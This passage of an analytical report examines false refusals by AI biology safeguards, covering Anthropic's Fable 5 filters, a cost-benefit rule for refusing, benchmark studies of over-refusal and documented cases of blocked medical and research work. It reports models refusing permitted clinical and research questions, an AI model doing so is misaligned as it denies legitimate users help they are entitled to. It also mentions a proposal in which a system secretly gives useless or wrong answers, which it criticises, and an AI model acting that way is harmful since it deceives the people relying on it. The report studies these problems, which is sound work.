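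Anthropic has also used the 85% figure for two different measurements. In August, it described an 85% cut in all biology fallbacks. In September, when it released Fable 5.1, it wrote that the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second measurement would be consistent with a filter that had improved a lot for students and patients but hardly changed for laboratory staff.

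Fable 5.1 kept the restriction on research biology, and questions about life-science research and development still went to Opus models. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again with strong biology safeguards. For users of the public model, the policy has therefore stayed broadly the same since the August revision. Anthropic allows everyday medicine and restricts research-level biology, but the public cannot see the boundary between them.

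### When a refusal is worth its cost

Was Anthropic right to block so much in June? One way to approach this is to ask when any single refusal does more good than harm. Let *p* be the chance that the person asking has a harmful purpose, *H* the added harm from answering such a person, and *B* the benefit that a legitimate user loses if the system refuses. The company should refuse when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

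One rule is to refuse a request when the harm the company can expect to prevent, *pH*, is greater than the benefit it can expect to destroy, (1 − *p*)*B*. Here *p* is the chance that the request has a harmful purpose, *H* is the harm if it does, and *B* is the benefit if it doesn't. This is the same as refusing when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm would be 10,000 times as large as the benefit, the company should refuse whenever the chance of a harmful purpose is above roughly 1 in 10,000. A company can therefore have a reason to refuse a technician it believes is almost certainly honest.

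Both *H* and *B* measure differences. *H* depends on uplift, so refusing to repeat PAHO's public guidance on inactivating Ebola samples would be hard to defend. *B* is the difference in value between the refused answer and the user's next best alternative. In the Claude app, that alternative is a reply from an Opus model, which may be adequate for a question about fever or fluids. For a technician using an API product with no fallback and no specialist to call, *B* could be most of the answer's value.

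The example below applies the rule to 1,000,000 requests, using invented numbers. Of these requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of those. The first version of the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests. The second wrongly blocks 0.75%, an 85% reduction.

| Invented example | 5% false-refusal rate | 0.75% false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 95 |
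| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,995 | about 7,500 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one | about 526 | about 79 |

Harmless requests make up 99.8% of those blocked under the first version and almost 99% under the second. Harmful requests are so rare that a small percentage of the 999,900 harmless ones is still much more than a large percentage of the 100 harmful ones. Even an accurate classifier will therefore mostly stop people who meant no harm, so setting it off is weak evidence against someone.

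The filter may still be justified. Under the decision rule, the first version is better than no filter if answering one harmful request does more than about 526 times as much damage as one false refusal. That condition is easy to meet if a few of the harmful requests could contribute to a pandemic, but much harder if most of the requests counted as harmful came from people who could never carry out their plans or who could get the same answer from a textbook.

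But a company usually has to decide how wide to make its filter's safety margin, not whether to have a filter at all. It should therefore compare the extra false refusals a wider margin causes with the extra harmful requests it stops. In the table, the broader filter stops no extra harmful requests, because both versions catch the same 95. If it caught 97, the company would be blocking about 42,500 more harmless requests to stop two more harmful ones, or roughly 21,000 for each. That might be worthwhile for the most dangerous laboratory knowledge, but it is very unlikely to be for questions about reading a test result.

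On this view, Anthropic's decision in June looks defensible if the company had no better classifier, since the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone. By August it had a better one, and most of the extra false refusals had become hard to justify. Judging whether the new margin is about right would require figures that Anthropic has not released, including how many harmful requests the narrower filter lets through.

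The example treats each request as a separate event, but an attacker would need many answers, could retry after a refusal, and could reuse a jailbreak that worked once. It also treats all false refusals as equally harmful. If 7,500 of them are spread across random users, each person loses a few minutes, but if most fall on a few hundred people working on the same outbreak, the model is nearly useless to the people who need it most. A company can count the requests it blocks, but it usually can't tell how useful the answers would have been.

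### Blocking the topic, the detail or part of the answer

So far the choice has been between answering and refusing, but companies can also choose what their safeguards look at.

The crudest safeguard blocks a topic or a pathogen's name. It is fast, takes little computation, and can't be bypassed with a persuasive story. But it works very badly for clinicians in an outbreak, who can hardly ask about isolation, symptoms or a negative test without naming the disease. A name filter also misses dangerous requests that leave the name out. Fable 5's first filter responded to meaning as well as words, but it covered such a broad subject that many users would have noticed little difference.

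A more precise design bases refusals on how much practical help the person is asking for. A doctor could then ask about fluids for a patient with Bundibugyo virus, while the system would still block a request for help growing the virus. Anthropic moved toward this design in August. It helps clinicians more than laboratory staff, whose questions are closer to the restricted topics. It is also harder for the classifier, which has to infer the level of detail requested from a few lines of text that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

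According to OpenAI's 2025 safety report for ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model works out where the content falls in the company's list of biological threats. The word "Ebola" may then lead to a closer look rather than a block. This is sensible for clinicians, provided that the second model can distinguish their work from the threats on the list.

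In August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5. It had trained its earlier models to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. That approach works when a request is plainly harmful or plainly innocent, but it handles dual-use questions badly. Safe-completion training instead scores the model's answer. The model loses reward for content that breaks the safety policy, in proportion to how serious the breach is. Within those limits, it earns reward for being helpful, which can include explaining what it has left out and suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful on dual-use questions than o3, which had the older training, and that GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

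Safe completions let the model apply the decision rule to each part of an answer separately. General advice on protective equipment has a high *B* and an *H* near zero, so the model should give it even if it withholds something else. A clinician asking about a suspected Ebola case could get everything they need this way. The technician might get an explanation of why the sample needs inactivating, the precautions to take and a pointer to the official guidance, but no instructions for inactivating it. This is nearly as good as a full answer if they can open the guidance, but it is in effect a refusal if they are offline or can't read the language.

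A partial answer can also mislead a technician who doesn't notice that a step is missing and so doesn't look elsewhere, as they would after a plain refusal. The model should therefore make clear that it has withheld something. The Frontier Model Forum lists an experimental idea that would do the reverse, in which a system that detected misuse would secretly slow down or give useless or wrong information. The Forum warns that this could severely mislead legitimate users. For a nurse or technician, it would be worse than any open refusal because they might act on the answer.

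Safe completions also depend on whether other safeguards act before or after the model answers. They are trained into the model, so a jailbreak can defeat them, and OpenAI still runs separate monitors on its biology-capable models. A monitor that reads the answer can let through a careful partial reply that omits the dangerous detail, but a classifier that blocks the request prevents the model from writing that reply.

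## How often do AI models refuse legitimate medical and biological questions?

Most AI models answer almost every harmless biology question, but a few of the most capable ones refuse many of them. Published rates vary widely, even for a single model. At launch, Anthropic put the rate for Claude Fable 5 at less than 5% of sessions, but DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives higher figures from two firms that test AI models. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The two lower figures cover a mix of tasks, most of them on other subjects.

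To measure false refusals, researchers collect questions that a model should answer and count how many it refuses, but people disagree about which biology questions a model should answer. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier tests that covered many topics. XSTest has 250 safe questions that look unsafe. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, and its results for 32 models suggest that those with stronger safety training also refuse more harmless requests. Three studies from July 2026 focus on biology and medicine, and their results range from almost no refusals to refusals of almost every question.

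### Harmless questions close to dangerous ones

The bottom tier of SecureBio's BioTIER test has 144 harmless questions, six on each of 24 subjects. Between April and June 2026, Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. They counted a refusal if the developer's filter blocked the question, or if the reply gave only general or related information instead of what was asked. They counted a partial answer, or one surrounded by warnings, as an answer.

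Most of the models answered over 98% of these questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest score, and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. The other strict Claude models, including Opus 4.8, answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. These strict models were also the most reliable at refusing the dangerous questions in BioTIER's upper tiers, where Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 96.4%.

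SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes over-refusal as "a minority failure mode" among general-access models. This is correct as a count of models, but a health worker uses one or two models, not 52. If a clinic's tool runs on one of the strict models, its staff can have legitimate questions refused that most other models would have answered.

The strict models mostly went wrong on the "close-to-boundary" subjects. Marshall and colleagues take this as a sign that the models misjudge where the danger starts, rather than restricting biology in general. Their figures support this only in part, because Sonnet 4.6 also refused some questions about ordinary biology. It refused 33 questions in at least seven of the ten runs. Of these, 23 were close to the boundary (38% of the boundary questions), and the other ten were on subjects such as protein engineering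 and structural biology (12% of the rest).

Some subjects in the test are close to frontline work. For each of these subjects, the table shows how many of the six questions the two strictest models refused in at least seven of ten runs.

| Subject | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics and surveillance | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Symptoms, vaccines and treatments | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Epidemiology | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
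| Virology | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Biosafety and biosecurity | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Evolution of pathogens | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

These results are fairly good for clinicians, and for a technician who wants to know what a test result means. They are worse for the same technician asking how to work safely, because the biosafety questions cover topics such as biosafety levels, risk assessment and types of protective equipment. A genomics team would have had the most trouble, because both models refused most of the questions about how pathogens evolve, even though these questions are about general concepts and SecureBio considers them harmless.

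With only six questions, though, a model that refused a third of all diagnostics questions would still have about a 9% chance of answering all six. The harmless questions are also shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, whereas a technician usually wants practical help. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A mostly conceptual test may therefore make the other developers' models look more helpful than they would be in a laboratory.

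### Research tasks with risky vocabulary

The second study, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), used tasks closer to a researcher's daily work. The team adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research, most with data files to analyse. One task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. Another 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional and hide a hazard, usually in the attached data. The models worked as agents, which means they could open files and use software over many steps. The team tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with specific agent software, and ran every task three times.

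The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, with Claude Opus models refusing the most. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model started to reason about the task. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%.

Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, for which refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62%. The design of the test made this result likely. The routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided such words and put the dangerous content in a file. A filter that mainly checks the text of the request would refuse the routine tasks and miss the hazardous ones. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters do react to surface text, partly because the configurations that refused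 many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones. That correlation would also appear if some providers blocked more biology than others, so it is limited evidence for their conclusion.

The 74% is also not a false-refusal rate. Wintermute and colleagues say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that an ideal agent might refuse some of them. They justify including the tasks by arguing that scientific journals had already published the methods, so a model that refuses them is stricter than the journals are. Some of the tasks would probably fall in BioTIER's middle tier, which SecureBio would open only to verified scientists. By that standard, a model should refuse them when the user is anonymous.

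Several of the study's authors work for LatchBio, which sells software to biologists, ran the tests on its own platform, and would benefit from models that complete more biological work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one co-author, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who wrote in May 2026 about using frontier AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration." SecureBio leans the other way because it works to prevent biological misuse, and several AI firms helped fund the development of BioTIER. I see no sign that either group distorted its results, but each chose its own questions, and the refusal rate depends heavily on that choice.

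*RefusalBench*, from May 2026, shows more clearly how much refusal rates depend on the provider. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same task and differ only in the target, which ranges from an ordinary human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. They gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times, and the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

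The provider predicted how often a model refused, but the developer's home region did not. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as through the others. That estimate is imprecise because so few models were involved, and a more cautious calculation gives a range of about 6 to 78. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, so Weidener and colleagues think the refusals came from something in the route of access rather than the model's judgement of each case.

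They also tried different standing instructions on five of the models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of the other three by 27 to 87. A charity that builds a chat service may therefore be able to change the rate of false refusals a great deal with some models, but hardly at all with Claude, by describing the service differently in its instructions. Few frontline workers design proteins, so the refusal rates themselves are weak evidence of how often models refuse frontline workers' questions.

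### Medical exams and rare diseases

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) used questions that look much more like medicine. They put eight standard question sets to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 through their APIs, asking each model each question once.

| Question set | What it contains | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
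|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Rare diseases to diagnose from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of tissue under a microscope | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exam questions with images | 400 | 8.0% |
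| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | X-rays and other scans | 429 | None |

The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set. Fable 5 refused or got wrong 258 MedQA questions, 215 of which all three other models answered correctly, so difficulty does not explain its refusals.

Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were about basic science. Step 1, the part of the exam on subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology, accounted for 92.3% of the questions it refused and 45.1% of those it answered. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions but only about 3% of the later ones, which focus more on patient care. The filter would probably have affected medical students revising for an exam much more often than doctors asking about treatment.

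RareBench is an exception to this pattern. It asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, which is a clearly clinical task, yet Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. Many involved inherited metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, that cannot be turned into weapons. The first prompt cast the model as an assistant to a specialist. Okonkwo and colleagues retried the refused cases with a plainer prompt that only listed the symptoms and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115.

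Okonkwo and colleagues report that the type of disease was the best predictor of a refusal. They give refusal rates for the four collections of cases in RareBench, from 99.7% in the one with the most metabolic disorders to 48.8% in one where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper labels these as results for the original prompt, but they must come from the second attempt, which used a plainer prompt. The four collections total 1,115 cases, the number Fable 5 had already refused once, and the rates work out to 1,011 refusals, which matches the total for the second attempt. Fable 5 refused nearly every case on the first attempt, whatever the disease, so the difference between diseases may well be real, but it describes only which cases got through on the second.

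Okonkwo and colleagues also checked whether blocked questions went to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic had described, and found no sign of this fallback. The API attributed all 1,945 refusals to Fable 5, which they treat as a mismatch with Anthropic's description. A simpler explanation is that nobody had switched fallback on. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, confirms that developers have to do this themselves, and the version online in June already included the instruction to name a fallback model in the request.

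The 99.4% refusal rate therefore applies only to products built on the API without fallback. In the Claude app, the same questions should have gone to Opus 4.8, an older model whose answers are often good enough. It refused none of the RareBench cases and put the correct disease first in 27.4% of them.

Switching on fallback does not fully solve the problem either. The API still returns the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or the account has reached its request limit for that model. A charity's chat service would be most likely to reach that limit during an outbreak, when many workers are asking about the same virus.

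### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of questions probably explains most of the variation in refusal rates. In the study by Okonkwo and colleagues, one model, accessed the same way throughout, had a refusal rate that ranged from zero on X-rays to 99.4% on rare diseases. The choice of model matters almost as much, since the other three models in the study refused none of the rare-disease cases, which came from RareBench.

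Whether a question is blocked can also depend on how the user reaches the model. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology filter in August, it released the new version first on its own apps and developer platform. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell the model through their cloud services, which were due to get the new filter later, according to an Anthropic help page. For a while, a hospital tool that used one of those services could have kept blocking a question that the Claude app would answer.

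Two users of the same product may also be treated differently. Anthropic is working to take account of "trust signals" from each account when it decides what to block, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Its filters also check everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and what the model remembers from earlier conversations. A technician who asks an innocent question could therefore trigger a filter by attaching a laboratory manual. BioTIER would not detect this, because it sends each question alone.

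Chance also plays a part. RareBench includes three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited connective tissue disorder, in the same collection. Fable 5 answered two and refused the third. Okonkwo and colleagues asked each question only once, so they cannot say how often repeating a question would give a different result. BioTIER's ten runs per question give a better measure of this variation.

### Changes over time

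All three July studies tested models from before Anthropic's August revision, so none of them shows what Fable 5 does now. Refusal rates can also change without any announcement. On 2 July, Marshall and colleagues repeated the BioTIER test on four models they had first tested in May. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions had changed by between 12 and 28 percentage points for three of the four models, two of which had become more permissive. No model's rate had changed by more than about two points on the harmless questions.

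Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most between May and July. Its refusal rate rose 28 percentage points on dangerous questions and barely changed on harmless ones. None of its refusals in May came from a filter at the API, but almost all of them did in July, so Google had presumably added one. This is good evidence that a company can make a model much stricter about dangerous biology without refusing many more harmless questions. It doesn't show that the last few points of strictness would have as little effect on harmless questions.

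In SecureBio's autumn runs of BioTIER, Claude Opus 5.5 refused two or three more of every hundred dangerous questions than Sonnet 4.6 had in the spring, and 20 to 39 more of every hundred harmless ones. This comparison assumes that the questions did not change between the two tests.

Weidener and colleagues compare models with a statistic called Youden's *J*, which puts both kinds of error into one number:

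*J* = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Based on BioTIER's figures, Sonnet 4.6 scores about 0.73, while Opus 5.5 scores about 0.36 in October and 0.56 in November. In *RefusalBench*, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although six models refused more often overall. Opus 4.7 refused more often than earlier versions but was no better at spotting the dual-use prompts, and its score was 65% lower.

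A weakness of the statistic is that it treats one missed risky request as exactly as bad as one false refusal. A company that fears a pandemic would give missed risky requests far more weight, and could reasonably prefer a model with a lower *J*. But that weighting cannot justify refusing more legitimate requests without catching more risky ones, which Opus 4.7 seems to have done.

Opus 5.5 has similar biology filters to Fable 5, so even after the August revision, this kind of filter was probably still blocking around four in ten of BioTIER's harmless questions in November. Anthropic may count more of those questions as dual-use virology than SecureBio does.

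Users of the Claude app would have received more answers than these figures suggest. When Opus 5.5's biology filter blocks a question, the app sends it to Opus 5, which has safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 is about as willing to answer as Opus 4.8 was, roughly one in eight of the harmless questions would go unanswered, instead of more than four in ten. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, though it would be easy to run.

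Anthropic takes a more favourable view of its biology filter. Since September it has charged API customers for biology requests that the filter blocks before the model writes anything, which it says will disrupt large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards. It does not charge for blocked cybersecurity requests. Its developer guide explains that biology is one of the categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives", but a low volume could just mean that few customers ask about biology. Its help page says that the false-positive rates in these categories are its lowest, but that only compares them with the other categories. Anthropic has not published the rates, so a charity paying for blocked questions about Ebola cannot check these claims.

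Companies do not have to rely so heavily on filters. LatchBio later ran BioSecBench-Refusal on Grok 4.6 and reported that it was the only model to get more than half of both kinds of task right. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself rather than a filter, and they seemed to depend on what the work was for. For instance, it would help to neutralise a toxin but not to redesign one. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done worse, so even a model's full name may not tell a user which behaviour to expect. LatchBio's post gives few exact figures, and a model that gets "above 50%" could still be refusing almost half of the legitimate tasks. Still, the result suggests that some false refusals elsewhere come from simple filters placed in front of models that could have judged the requests better.

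### Questions from real health workers

None of these studies used questions that frontline health workers had asked. SecureBio's specialists wrote theirs, Wintermute and colleagues adapted theirs from journals, and Okonkwo and colleagues took theirs mostly from exams and research collections. The refusal rate for real workers could be higher or lower. Many of a community health worker's questions are probably about fever, malaria and doses of common medicines, and even the strict models seem to answer most questions of that kind. But a technician in an Ebola laboratory asks about a virus on the US list of the most tightly regulated pathogens, wants practical detail, and may ask twenty such questions in a night.

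Real conversations also differ from tests in ways that could affect the filters. A worker explains the situation, attaches a photograph or a guideline, and asks follow-up questions, while BioTIER allows only a single question. The worker may be writing in Swahili or French. Marshall and colleagues tested only English, but SecureBio plans to add other languages. Until someone tests these, a good score in English is weak evidence about what a nurse in Ituri would experience.

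The companies could answer much of this themselves. Anthropic stored Fable 5 traffic partly to find false refusals. It could identify accounts belonging to hospitals, charities and health ministries, have specialists review a sample of their blocked questions, and publish the share that were safe to answer. Researchers without access to those records could ask a few outbreak laboratories to write down their questions for a week, then submit those questions to the models through both the app and the API.

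## What do false refusals cost patients, laboratories and outbreak responses?

No published study appears to link false refusals to patient outcomes. There are a few first-hand accounts of blocked work, mostly from researchers rather than frontline health workers, and some studies of how much AI models help clinicians when they answer. These are enough for a rough estimate of the harm, but most of the numbers in it have to be guesses.

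### Documented cases

In 2026, after Lassa fever resurged in Nigeria and the federal government called for vaccines, a researcher asked three AI models for help designing one. The researcher wanted to choose which sequences to work from based on the genetic diversity of the Lassa viruses circulating in Nigeria. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited what they would provide. The third model helped, and the researcher now has designs ready for laboratory evaluation.

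The refusals seem to have delayed this researcher but not stopped the project. The designs still have to be tested, so we don't yet know whether the third model's help was any good. It is unclear whether these were false refusals, because a scheme like BioTIER might reserve this kind of help with Lassa virus for verified scientists.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) describes a case closer to hospital work, in clinical metagenomics, which means sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find out what is infecting them. Most of that material is usually human, so laboratories try to remove the human part first. Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote a prompt asking for a literature review on how one removal method works. The pair gave it to two Claude models and four open-weight models, all with tools for finding and reading papers.

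Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other models all answered, and Quick graded their reports. The older Claude Opus 5's report scored 75% and cost $2.15. The open-weight models' seven reports scored from 60% to 85% and cost between 4 and 99 cents each.

The test used a single question, and the person who wrote the prompt also graded the answers. One open-weight model scored 85% on one setting and 60% on another, so the ranking means little. But the refusal is hard to defend, because the prompt asked for a summary of published work on a diagnostic method. The refusal would have mattered less in the Claude app, where Opus 5 would have answered instead.

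A filter can also affect all of someone's work rather than one question. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that in June, Claude Fable 5 switched essentially every session on Mike Famulare's account to the weaker Opus 4.8 at the first message, even if the message was only "Hello". Famulare works on disease modelling at the Gates Foundation. The greeting can hardly have set off the filter, but something stored in a disease modeller's account may have.

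The most serious claim appears in The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which states that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. In spring 2026, an outbreak of Andes virus, a hantavirus that can sometimes pass from person to person, was linked to the cruise ship M/V Hondius. The article gives no source for the claim and does not say what the researchers asked or how long the problem lasted. No account from the CDC seems to be public.

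Another reason for caution is that the CDC's parent department had cut off its employees' access to Claude through its own systems before the outbreak because of the government's dispute with Anthropic, according to the news site NOTUS. If that ban still applied in May, CDC staff must have been using Claude some other way, or the ban may have been misreported as a safety filter. Staff could still use ChatGPT Enterprise and Google Gemini, according to a department spokesperson quoted in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*.

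Claude did block some hantavirus questions at the time. In the technology forum thread *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell and other users reported that it paused chats about developing a vaccine and modelling the virus's spread, but that general questions about the virus caused no trouble. Nothing in the thread suggests these users were health workers, but CDC staff could easily have asked similar questions, which makes the claim more plausible. One user defended the filter, arguing that nobody could reliably tell an amateur disease researcher from a bioterrorist without an interview.

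Even if the CDC claim is true, it would be hard to find a patient who suffered as a result. The United States brought home 18 passengers who might have been exposed to hantavirus, and all completed monitoring without a confirmed infection, according to Xinhua's *U.S. concludes Hantavirus response effort, no U.S. cases detected* (2026).

No hospital, reference laboratory or outbreak team seems to have published a first-hand account of a false refusal. This could mean that frontline workers rarely meet refusals, or that few of them use AI models for sensitive questions. They may also be too busy to write about it, and a nurse whose clinic tool returns an error message may not know that a safety filter caused it. The people in the documented cases knew how to compare several models, so they were more likely than most health workers to notice a refusal and to get round it.

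### What an answer is worth in a clinic

The best-known evidence on AI help in low-resource clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during visits and warn them of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

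Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues estimated that using it across all of Penda's clinics would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000. OpenAI helped run the study and had an interest in a good result, although the reviewers were independent.

Fewer errors should mean healthier patients, but the study could not show that. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

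Nobody seems to have counted how many of these visits touched on topics that a biology filter might block. Probably very few did, because people mostly go to a primary care clinic with coughs, fevers, stomach trouble and injuries. The study also doesn't measure how a strictly filtered model would have performed, because GPT-4o came out before OpenAI began treating its models as High risk in biology.

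Before its August revision, Fable 5 refused roughly 3% of the licensing-exam questions that focus on patient care. As a pessimistic guess, suppose a filter had stopped AI Consult in 3% of visits, with no fallback, and that the tool's benefit was spread evenly across visits. Penda would then have lost the chance to prevent diagnostic errors in about 660 visits a year and treatment errors in about 870. The real loss with a current model would probably be much smaller but not zero, and Penda is only one chain of clinics.

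Clinicians might also not notice when a tool like this refuses a request. AI Consult ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. If the developer of a similar tool had not planned for blocked requests, the software might show no warning, and the clinician could assume nothing was wrong.

Community health workers ask a different mix of questions. In Rwanda, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected more than 5,000 clinical questions from about 100 community health workers in four districts. They reported in 2025 that five AI models gave better answers than local clinicians did, but they were studying answer quality rather than refusals. Putting the same questions to today's filtered models, in both English and Kinyarwanda, would be an inexpensive way to measure a false-refusal rate for real frontline workers.

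Doctors may benefit too. In a trial in Pakistan by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, physicians trained to use GPT-4o scored about 71% on written diagnostic cases, while those with only conventional resources scored about 43%. That is a large gain, but the physicians had no patients waiting and could not phone a colleague.

This work suggests that AI answers can be valuable in clinics where filters would rarely interfere. There seem to be no comparable trials for laboratories and outbreak teams, where filters would interfere more.

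### From a refusal to a harm

A false refusal harms someone only if several other things also go wrong. One way to estimate the total cost is to multiply four terms:

cost = questions asked × false-refusal rate × share with no timely substitute × loss per unanswered question

Suppose health workers ask 10,000 legitimate questions and a model falsely refuses 5% of them, or 500. For 80% of those, the worker finds the answer in time from a colleague, a guideline or another model. That leaves 100 questions without a timely answer. The 10,000, 5% and 80% are invented, and the table compares them with what is known.

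| Term | Invented value | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate questions asked | 10,000 | AI companies could estimate it from their records but have not published a figure for health workers |
| False-refusal rate | 5% | Yes for test questions, but not for frontline workers' own questions |
| Share of refused questions with no timely substitute | 20% | No |
| Loss per unanswered question | Left open | No, although the Penda study measured errors prevented per visit |

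The third term has to describe the questions that the model refused, not questions in general, because this can change the answer a lot. Suppose 9,000 of the questions are about routine care. The model refuses 1% of these, and 15% of routine questions have no timely substitute. The other 1,000 come from laboratories handling dangerous viruses. The model refuses 41% of these, and 65% of the laboratory questions have no timely substitute.

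Across all 10,000 questions, the refusal rate is still 5% and the share with no substitute is still 20%. But 280 questions now go unanswered, because the model refuses most often where workers have the fewest alternatives. About 266 of the 280 come from laboratories, which asked only a tenth of all the questions. An average over all health workers could therefore make the problem look much smaller than it is.

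Laboratory technicians probably have fewer alternatives to an AI model than clinicians do. A clinician with a question about fluids can ask almost any other clinician. Free official guidance covers many laboratory questions, but few people could help a technician apply it to unfamiliar equipment in the middle of the night.

Help with advanced research might be harder to replace. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". It also says the model can help someone developing a new treatment. If both statements are right, some legitimate researchers must also be losing help they could not find anywhere else. This argument applies much less to a district technician, whose questions mostly have published answers.

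The last term, the loss per unanswered question, is the hardest to estimate because it varies so much. Most unanswered questions probably do the patient no harm, but a few could do a great deal, especially in an outbreak, where a mistake about one patient can affect people that patient has never met. If each patient infects 1.5 others on average, a single missed case leads to about seven more infections over the next three rounds of transmission. Finding the patient would prevent only some of those infections, and the AI model's answer would be only one of many factors in whether anyone found the patient. Still, an average loss calculated from ordinary clinic visits would leave this harm out.

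An ordinary clinical trial is unlikely to show how much false refusals harm patients. The Penda study covered almost 40,000 visits and could not detect an effect of the whole tool on how patients felt. If refusals removed 3% of the tool's benefit, a trial would have to detect an effect about 33 times smaller. That would take roughly 1,100 times as many visits, because the number needed grows with the square of that reduction. It would be far more practical to study the places where refusals are concentrated, and to measure delays and mistakes in the laboratory rather than deaths.

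AI companies do consider the harm from false refusals. OpenAI executives told staff that its models should not refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. This worry is sensible, but a company cannot know what refusal rate is too high without figures for the last two terms.

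### When the answer would have been wrong

Sometimes the refused answer would have been wrong, and the refusal would have protected the patient. The estimate so far leaves out these cases because it assumes that the answer would have helped.

In the metagenomics test, Constantinides and Quick found that the models were factually very accurate overall, but some repeated a claim that methods of this kind cannot detect RNA viruses, citing a study that had not tested for them. A laboratory that believed the claim might have rejected a method that could have found Ebola or Lassa, which are both RNA viruses. After a refusal, the staff would at least have gone to the original papers.

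People do act on wrong answers, even after training. In a second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from GPT-4o. All of the physicians had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Those physicians scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others.

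Let *a* be the chance that the model's answer is right, *G* the good that a right answer does, and *W* the harm that a wrong one does. On average, an answer is worth

*a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *W*

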